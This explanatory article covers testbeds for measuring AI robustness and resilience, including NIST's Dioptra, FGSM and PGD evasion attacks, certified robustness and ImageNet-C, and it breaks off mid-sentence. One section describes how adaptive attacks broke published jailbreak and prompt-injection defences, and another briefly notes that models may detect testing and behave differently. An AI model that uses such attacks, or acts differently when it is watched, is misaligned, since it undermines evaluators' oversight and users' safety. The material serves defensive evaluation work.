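# Testbeds for measuring the robustness and resilience of AI systems

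## What a testbed is and what it is meant to measure

A testbed is a reusable setting for running a system under chosen conditions to find out how well it works, how it fails and whether it recovers. It consists of software and data, instruments that record what happens, and rules for its use. The idea is older than computing. Aircraft engine makers bolt a new engine to a stand, feed it bad fuel or freezing air, and read the gauges before anyone flies with it. Testbeds for artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same method to programs that recognise road signs, steer robot arms or book flights. The tester blurs the picture, jams the arm or cuts off the booking service, and measures how much of the program's performance remains.

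The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a May 2025 bill from five US senators, defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, try out testbeds as a way of developing standards for AI. When NIST published the draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it was still asking the public how to define the basic terms of AI testing.

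People most often confuse a testbed with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares the two by the evidence each can yield. A benchmark lets anyone compare systems on one narrow property, but its results don't support conclusions about behaviour outside its protocol. A testbed allows repeated experiments under stated conditions, and its results hold only for the hardware, software, workload and timing tested. A tester can easily combine the two by loading a benchmark's tasks into a testbed and running them again with half the tools broken. Benchmarks remain popular partly because they need few resources. In the announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they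 cannot meet every objective.

A pilot gives testers less control than a testbed does, because they can't control conditions such as the weather or customers' behavior. The legal term for a pilot in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act is "testing in real-world conditions", which means temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Monitoring comes later, once the system is in use, and the people doing it wait for problems to occur instead of causing them deliberately, as a testbed's users do. The same article describes monitoring as the provider collecting and reviewing experience with a system on the market to identify any need for correction.

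### The parts of a testbed

Singh and colleagues give an example that helps distinguish the parts of a testbed. A warehouse robot's real control software runs against a simulated warehouse, while one real gripper holds a real load on a test stand.

The system under test is whatever the result will be about, here the control software. Identifying it takes more care with language models, because people rarely use a bare model. They use an AI agent, which is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop of action is the agent's scaffold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 on 500 tasks, each a reported software problem to repair. It solved 63.5% of them on average in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, so a score for Devstral-2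 is close to meaningless unless the scaffold is also reported.

The environment is everything the system acts on and everything that responds to it. For the robot, that means the simulated aisles and the physical load, and for an agent it may be a mock web shop or a copy of a database. The environment has to return to the same starting state before every run so that changes from one run don't carry over to the next. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore treats the reset rule as just as much a part of the test as the task.

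The next part of a testbed is its source of disturbances. A perturbation changes something that should not matter. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) rewords "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", or reorders the fields in a database's reply. Fault injection deliberately breaks a component, for instance by making a tool time out. In an adversarial attack, an opponent, or a program simulating one, searches for the change that does the most damage. A system can cope well with random noise and still fail under a deliberate attack, so testers have to report which kind of disturbance produced a result.

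A testbed needs a success check, which testers often call an oracle, to decide whether a run succeeded. It may be a rule, a program, a human judge or another model. Bjarnason and colleagues used automated software tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer at least in part, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for arithmetic but works badly for a robot, which may put the box in the right place after hitting a shelf on the way.

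One reason to log forces and commands, with the time of each, is that the log can show a collision that the robot's final position does not. The log must also cover the apparatus. Singh and colleagues point out that one missing calibration file can make an otherwise complete record of contact forces useless as evidence of safety.

Isolation keeps a failure inside the testbed. For the warehouse robot, it consists of a separate network, a guarded work area and a relay that stops the robot when contact exceeds the permitted limit. The relay has to work independently of the software under test, because a stop command that shares a queue with the robot's other messages will not get through if that queue is blocked.

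The last part is the rules of access, which set out who may bring a system, what they may change and who sees the results. According to the European Commission, the EU's testing and experimentation facilities, large sites that combine physical and virtual equipment, are open to all technology providers across Europe. Other testbeds are open only to their owner's staff.

Testers may be developers, buyers or outside auditors, and their role limits what they can test. A developer can usually inspect the system's internals, change the system and test it again. A buyer knows the conditions in its own hospital or warehouse far better than the developer, but can often use the model only through the supplier's interface. An outside auditor has no product to defend, but depends on others for access. NIST addresses its draft on benchmarks to much the same groups, and expects procurement staff to be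 among those reading the results.

### Robustness and resilience

In its report on a pilot of the ARIA evaluation programme, NIST (2025) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", wording taken from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. The definition does not specify which circumstances count or how much loss of performance is tolerable, so the designers of each testbed must decide both.

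Rabanser and colleagues turn the idea into a number by dividing accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it:

R = min(accuracy under disturbance ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when tools fail scores 0.75, the second rate divided by the first. An agent that falls from 40% to 30% gets the same score, so the ratio should be reported with the baseline. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the disturbance.

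The usual source for a definition of resilience is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. It describes systems as resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events" or unforeseen changes in their surroundings and use, or if they can keep their functions and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. This definition overlaps a good deal with robustness. The chapter also uses a narrower one, "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which refers specifically to recovery, an ability that robustness does not cover.

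Suppose two programs sort invoices, and each files 90 in every 100 correctly. The supplier database that both depend on goes down for an hour, and both fall to 60. When the database returns, the first program climbs back to 90 within minutes. The second has stored the database's error messages as if they were supplier records, and it stays at 60 until an engineer restarts it. A tester who measured only during the outage would give the two the same robustness score, about 0.67. The difference lies in what happens afterwards, and it takes a test that keeps running after the fault has ended, with a clock in the log, to find it. (Formulas for recovery over time build on exactly such a record.)

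The distinction between robustness and resilience is less clear for agents. If a tool times out and the agent tries again and finishes the job, the success check records an ordinary success. The resulting accuracy figure is reported as robustness and doesn't show that the agent recovered from a failure.

### Control, and why identical runs differ

In a controlled test, the tester knows which version of the model and which data are used, and which faults are introduced and when. The tester can also tell one cause from another. If the robot drops a box after the tester dims the lights, and a colleague updated the gripper's software that morning, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. The usual remedy is a baseline run that differs from the test run in only one respect. A second run with the same settings should also give the same result, or at least one within the same narrow range.

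Configurability is the freedom to choose other settings. It is distinct from control, and a testbed can have either without the other. A sealed simulator with one road, one car and one kind of rain may be perfectly controlled but hardly configurable. A live website with a hundred switches is highly configurable but poorly controlled. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* achieves both by separating the workload (task, environment, reset rule and success check), the driver that generates the actions, and the operating setting, such as clean or under stress. A tester can then change one while holding the other two constant.

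Adding settings to a testbed also increases the number of configurations that nobody has tried. Ten settings with three values each make 59,049 configurations, and a tester may have time to run only two hundred. Only the conditions that somebody actually ran provide evidence, and Singh and colleagues insist on distinguishing them from the conditions a testbed could produce.

Tests of language models are hard to repeat exactly. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, identical requests often get different answers. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The company, quoted by the programmer Simon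 Willison, explains that servers handle requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. The batch size very slightly changes the arithmetic for each request, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

Software that keeps the arithmetic independent of the batch made all 1,000 answers identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in one widely used serving program. A buyer or auditor who reaches a model through a company's hosted interface generally cannot turn this software on.

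Small differences between runs grow when the system being tested is an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, and the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks in one run and 25.2% in another, even though the temperature was 0 and nothing had been changed. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. So if a tester runs an agent once with faults and once without, a three-point drop may be due to chance alone.

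Researchers can account for variation between runs by repeating them and reporting the spread of results, but this is not yet routine. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still ran its main experiment once per task, though it later repeated parts of the experiment to check how much the results varied.

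Rabanser and colleagues treat this variation between runs as a matter of consistency, which they separate from robustness. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so readers also need its success rate to interpret the figure.

### Validity and the price of realism

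A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. If a "robustness" test only rewords the instructions, a high score is evidence of robustness to rewording and little else. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. The success check is a common weak point. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a tester grades a detector against the detector's own labels, so the score measures agreement with those labels and leaves out any unsafe state the detector overlooks.

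External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the testbed. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot policy that passes a huge suite of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real machine, because the simulated gripper yielded too perfectly and the simulated clock had no timing irregularities. More runs in the same simulator would not have helped, because they would all have shared these errors. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats as a threat to validity.

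Making a testbed more realistic tends to reduce the tester's control. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, describes realism as a ladder. On a low rung, the agent answers a fixed prompt, and a good score proves only that it can write plausible text about networks. Higher up, it acts inside a sandbox, where a repair that reads well may fail. Higher still, it works on a live test network, where the tools' answers may change over time, as they do on real networks, so the tester can no longer be sure that two agents faced the same problem. Danger also increases with realism. A late message that corrupts some data in a simulation can move a powered arm on the test stand.

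Trying to make a test more repeatable can also make it less realistic. Setting a model's temperature to 0 is a simple way to try to reduce variation between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this for DeepSWE-preview in their minimal scaffold, its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the runs still varied. The test then measured a much weaker system than the one people would actually use.

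Making a test more realistic tends to make it harder to control, although better instruments can improve both. Recorded sensor data from a real street, for example, is realistic and repeatable, but the recorded cars will not brake if the system under test swerves. Some testers run both a controlled test and a realistic one instead of looking for a compromise. FRAME, an evaluation programme described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), puts commercial AI systems through the same scenarios twice, once with scripted chatbot sessions and once with panels of people who use the system as they normally would.

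## Dioptra, NIST's platform for testing models against attacks

NIST built Dioptra, a free software testbed, to measure how much damage attacks do to machine-learning models and how much of it defences prevent. It was first used on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a category such as "stop sign". Attackers and defenders of these programs were already trying to outdo each other, but, as NIST explains in the documentation, researchers had mostly tested defences under a narrow range of conditions. A defence that worked against one attack, on one model and one set of pictures, might do nothing elsewhere. Trying every combination of attack, defence, model and dataset takes many runs. Dioptra lets researchers swap these pieces easily and records the combinations they ran, though it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

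NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had a version of Dioptra by 2021, when *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner et al., 2021) described it as a way to evaluate the security of machine learning. Open-source development started in 2022, and the software remained a preliminary version until NIST released version 1.0.0 on 26 July 2024, according to the NIST spokesperson in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Version 1.1.0 followed on 19 February 2026, according to the Python Package Index feed *recent updates for dioptra-platform* (2026). NIST now presents Dioptra as a platform for testing trustworthiness more broadly, including fairness and privacy, but its attack tests are still the best way to understand how it works.

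### Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks

An evasion attack changes the model's input without changing the model itself. The attacker may alter the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice, or stick a printed, colourful patch on a real object. A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training data, for instance by adding pictures or switching their labels. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs to uncover secret information. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an early NIST draft, lists several possible secrets: the model's internal parameters, its training data, or simply whether one person's record was in that data.

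Attackers can combine these methods. They can use the answers from an oracle attack to train a substitute model that behaves much like the original. They can then inspect the substitute freely and alter pictures to fool it. Many of those pictures will also fool the original, a property that Tabassi and colleagues call transferability. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore gives it only limited protection.

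The list of attacks keeps changing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin (2026) presents a new draft taxonomy focused on attacks on AI agents. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

### How an experiment is put together

The smallest piece of a Dioptra experiment is a task, a Python function that does one job, such as loading a dataset, training a model or altering images. The user chains tasks into a reusable "entrypoint", which sets their order and which results pass from one to the next. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes one entrypoint that prepares data, trains a model and saves it, and another that loads a dataset, computes an attack on it and saves the altered images.

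A job is a run of an entrypoint with particular settings, such as the name of the dataset or the strength of the attack. NIST's *Entrypoints* calls these settings "knobs". A job can also use a file saved by an earlier job, so a tester can train a model once and then attack it many times. Before anything runs, Dioptra checks that the parts of the recipe are compatible. For example, it rejects a recipe that passes a line of text to a task that needs a table of data.

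Dioptra automatically saves a snapshot, or fixed version, of each component, so later edits to an attack's code don't change the record of earlier tests. Someone else with the snapshots, the data and similar hardware can rerun the job. If the attack or the training uses random numbers, the results will probably differ slightly unless the tester made the random seed one of the settings.

*Dioptra*, NIST's public description of the project, lists three uses in model testing. In first-party testing, developers assess their own model while they build it. In second-party testing, a buyer assesses a model before acquiring it, and in third-party testing, an auditor assesses the model. Many evasion attacks need access to the model's internals, which buyers often don't have. The Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed, described in FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*,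 offers attack tests to power companies.

Dioptra also has a practical weakness when suppliers and auditors share it. It has user accounts, but the project description lists access controls as "coming soon", and NIST's *Dioptra Components* mentions only a single, public group of users. A supplier that wants to hide part of its work from an auditor probably needs a separate installation.

### One experiment, worked through

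Suppose a tester wants to know how well a program that reads handwritten digits withstands evasion attacks. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The tester first has to say how much the attacker may change. The usual answer is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest permitted change to any one pixel. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, then for every pixel i:

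|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.40 may end up anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. The budget is a proxy for requiring that the right answer stay the same, since a person should still be able to read the digit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick way to spend this budget. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a tutorial that uses it to fool a digit classifier. The method starts from the loss, L, a number that is high when the model gives the true label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. FGSM ignores the steepness and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

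x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

When ε is 0.1, a pixel at 0.40 goes to 0.50 if its gradient is +0.003 and to 0.30 if its gradient is −2.7. The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

Small changes can do so much damage because they all push the loss in the same direction. If each of the 784 gradients has a size of 0.01, FGSM raises the loss by roughly 0.1 × 784 × 0.01, or 0.78. Random noise of the same strength changes about half the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, so its effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.03. A classifier's good results on noisy pictures are therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

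FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and the gradient may be quite different a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the size of one step, perhaps a tenth of ε, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Testers often run the attack from several random starting points within the budget. With 40 steps, PGD needs about 40 times as much computation as FGSM, but it usually finds worse failures.

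As a defence, the tester tries adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data. The tester makes those pictures with FGSM to save time. The experiment compares two models, one with the defence and one without. The tester runs each model once on clean pictures and then against two attacks at three strengths each, for a total of 14 evaluations. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

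| ε | No defence, FGSM | No defence, PGD | FGSM-trained, FGSM | FGSM-trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 68% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 5% | 94% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0% | 91% | 6% |

If the tester had run only FGSM, the defence would have looked excellent. At ε = 0.2, FGSM lowers the defended model's accuracy only from 98% to 94%, a robustness ratio of 0.96, but under PGD the ratio is 0.42. The model has learned to handle the pictures FGSM makes, and an attacker who adjusts the pictures over several steps regains most of the advantage. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean pictures by one percentage point, a common kind of loss according to Tabassi and colleagues.

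Raising ε to 0.5 is a quick way to check the attack itself. The attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the table still shows 70% accuracy, the attack has a bug or has got stuck.

Testers also choose the budget. SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Neural Networks on MNIST dataset*, another tutorial, limits the total Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures to 3.0. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8, and turning nine black pixels completely white gives 3.0. Accuracy under one kind of budget therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy under the other. Neither budget represents a printed patch, or the fog and blur that damage pictures without an attacker.

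### Attacks adapted to the defence

The main objection to such a table is that its results hold only for the attacks that were run. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Accuracy under the tested attacks is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, which may be far lower.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers regularly broke published image defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Such attacks usually succeeded because they were adaptive, meaning that the attacker had studied the defence and changed the attack to counter it.

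Some defences flatten the model's gradients, which is called gradient masking. FGSM and PGD then no longer find a useful direction, so the model's measured accuracy under attack is high. But images that fool the model still exist. An attacker can train a substitute model whose gradients are intact, use it to create such images, and transfer them to the defended model. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that obfuscated gradients give "a false sense of security".

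Nasr and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of language models. Developers of these models try to prevent jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else. Many papers tested defences against a fixed list of old attack prompts. Others used a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence, often with little computing power.

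To see what this missed, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attack: following gradients, training another language model to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and a contest with more than 500 people. The automated methods scored each round of attempts and used the scores to improve the next. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successes by hand in case an attack had exploited the scoring program without beating the defence.

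Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against the adapted attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add marks or reminders to help the model stick to the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adapted search more than 95% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injections. Its rate went from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.
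- Four separate detectors screened text for attacks. Three of them let more than 90% of attacks succeed, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
- MELON runs the model a second time on a different request and looks for suspicious similarities. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with it.

The MELON result is perhaps the most useful for testbed designers, because the defence stayed the same while the attacker's knowledge changed. A report that omits what the attacker knew leaves out one of the test's most important settings.

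The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, regardless of effort. A casual attacker with few resources would do much worse. They also followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the percentages don't rank the defences against one another. On a selected subset of cases, the human contestants succeeded every time and the search 69% of the time, but that compares the combined efforts of a crowd with a single program. Nasr and colleagues still see some practical value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attacks.

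The usefulness of Dioptra's attack library depends on people continuing to add to it. The platform's design makes it easy to add a new attack and rerun it on every model, but someone still has to read the defence's code and invent the attack.

### What NIST's 2026 proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, and said it showed that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The formal theorem is narrower. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Vassilev's theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

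A policy that blocks harmful prompts blocks infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them, with n equal to a million. A short program could go through all the prompts and all possible proofs in order, stop at the first pair the checker accepts, and output that prompt. Besides a fixed amount of code, the program needs only about 20 bits to store the number one million. It is therefore much shorter than a million bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

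Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but the theorem alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The truth that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without verifying that truth. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and lets nothing through, although it would be useless. The case against *useful* guardrails rests more on Vassilev's informal argument that human language is ambiguous, which gives attackers practically unlimited ways to disguise a request. The record that Nasr and colleagues compiled supports that argument but doesn't prove it.

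A test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens, and a suite of a million tests covers one in 10⁴⁴ of them. Real models accept much longer prompts, and Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to try them all. A random sample of ordinary requests can still give a good estimate of how often ordinary users will run into trouble, but not of how often attackers will succeed, because attackers look for the failures that the sample missed.

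### Certificates, standard suites and continual updating

One alternative to searching for attacks is certified robustness, which means proving that no attack within the budget can succeed. For example, a classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and choose between two categories by whether the total is above zero. Changing each pixel by at most ε can change the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the total is 2.0 and that sum is 8, no change smaller than 0.25 per pixel can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

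Neural networks need more elaborate calculations. Some methods calculate upper and lower limits layer by layer, and these tend to loosen as they pass through the network. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer has at least a share p of the total, with p above one half, no change to the picture of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.64. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small, stated chance of error.

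A certificate gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so using both gives a range. Suppose a tester could certify the defended model's correct answers on 12% of the pictures at ε = 0.2. Since the model scored 41% under PGD in the table above, its true worst-case accuracy would lie between 12% and 41%. The guarantee covers only the kind of change in its definition, which does not include a printed patch. Certificates are also hard to apply to language, where there is no agreed ε for rewording a sentence.

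Another response is to have everyone run the same strong attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a varied set of image attacks with no parameters to tune, which makes it harder for testers to weaken an attack by choosing bad settings. RobustBench, a standardised benchmark from the same year, serves a similar purpose. Such suites rule out many careless claims and make results easier to compare. But their attacks are fixed, so a developer can end up building a defence tailored to them. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat passing automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that researchers also try to break their own defences by hand.

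Vassilev proposes continual updating, in which attack teams search for new prompts, developers strengthen the guardrails against each one, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a similar proposal from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who wants every model update or change of prompt to trigger a set of attacks automatically. Dioptra's saved jobs suit that routine well because rerunning them will show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Finding a new weakness still takes people or programs that can try attacks outside the saved set.

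## Image perturbation suites and whether they predict real conditions

Fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens affect cameras far more often than attackers do. To test how well a model copes with them, researchers apply ready-made filters, such as artificial fog, to labelled photographs and measure how much accuracy the model loses. A perturbation suite is a collection of these filters with fixed settings. Unlike Dioptra's optimised attacks, the filters don't depend on the model, so every model gets the same damaged pictures. Testers usually care about real fog, so the results are useful to them only if artificial fog harms models in much the same way.

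### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard suite. They started from the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote programs for 15 "corruptions" in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
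- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity. That makes 75 damaged versions of every picture, or 3.75 million test pictures in total, and none of them required a new photograph.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

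CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. Here is a small example with invented error rates and only two corruptions:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new model | 24% | 30% | 35% | 42% | 50% | 59% | 216 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 65% | 72% | 78% | 85% | 360 |
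| Noise, new model | 24% | 40% | 52% | 68% | 82% | 90% | 332 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 44% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 90% | 94% | 400 |

The corruption error is 216/360 = 60% for fog and 332/400 = 83% for noise, so the mean corruption error (mCE) is 71.5%. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

But the new model was also better on clean pictures. The relative corruption error allows for this by subtracting the clean error at each severity before dividing. This gives (216 − 120)/(360 − 220), or 69%, for fog and (332 − 120)/(400 − 220), or 118%, for noise. The new model still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy pictures, but noise lowers its accuracy more than it lowers AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks, where most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor to AlexNet,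 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%.

The design gives the tester good control because only the filter differs between the clean run and the damaged one. However, the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy pictures also contain a little compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, since this would make a model look more robust than it is, and they supply four others for tuning.

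The assumptions are harder to defend. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. But their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruption types equally, even though snow, for example, is rare in Dubai. They also expected progress on such a varied suite to indicate general robustness.

### Effective robustness and natural shifts

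Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the pictures a model learned from and the pictures it is later given. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it was created by editing pictures, and natural if the photographs are unedited. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Others used objects in varied scenes, video frames, and photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified.

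Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard pictures to 75% on the shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost nearly three times as much. Their solution was to fit a curve, β, through the results of 78 standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any level of standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that curve:

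ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

Suppose the curve gives 69% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 80% for a model with 90%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +6 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has −4.

A high value doesn't always mean that a model is more accurate under real conditions. On one set of video frames, models trained against attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve. But the training had reduced ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50 models trained this way were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this direct change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

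Robustness to synthetic corruptions hardly transferred to natural shifts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

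This is strong evidence against reading the mCE as a measure of general robustness. It is much weaker evidence about weather, because none of the seven natural shifts consisted of foggy or snowy photographs. A filter could imitate fog well and still not predict how a model performs on a new batch of ordinary snapshots. Taori and colleagues leave open the possibility that particular corruptions predict particular natural shifts. In their data, brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most corruptions, but training on those two filters didn't make models much more robust to the natural shifts.

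### Comparing artificial weather with real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) makes the more direct comparison. It tests segmentation models, all trained on the Cityscapes set of street photographs, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The paper applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3, then compares the models' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

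The average score over all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness filter makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions on average, though not for every one, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather.

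That conclusion is too generous, because the correlations use raw scores. A better model tends to score higher on clear, artificially damaged and really damaged pictures alike, which produces a correlation even if the filter imitates nothing. Four invented models show how misleading this can be:

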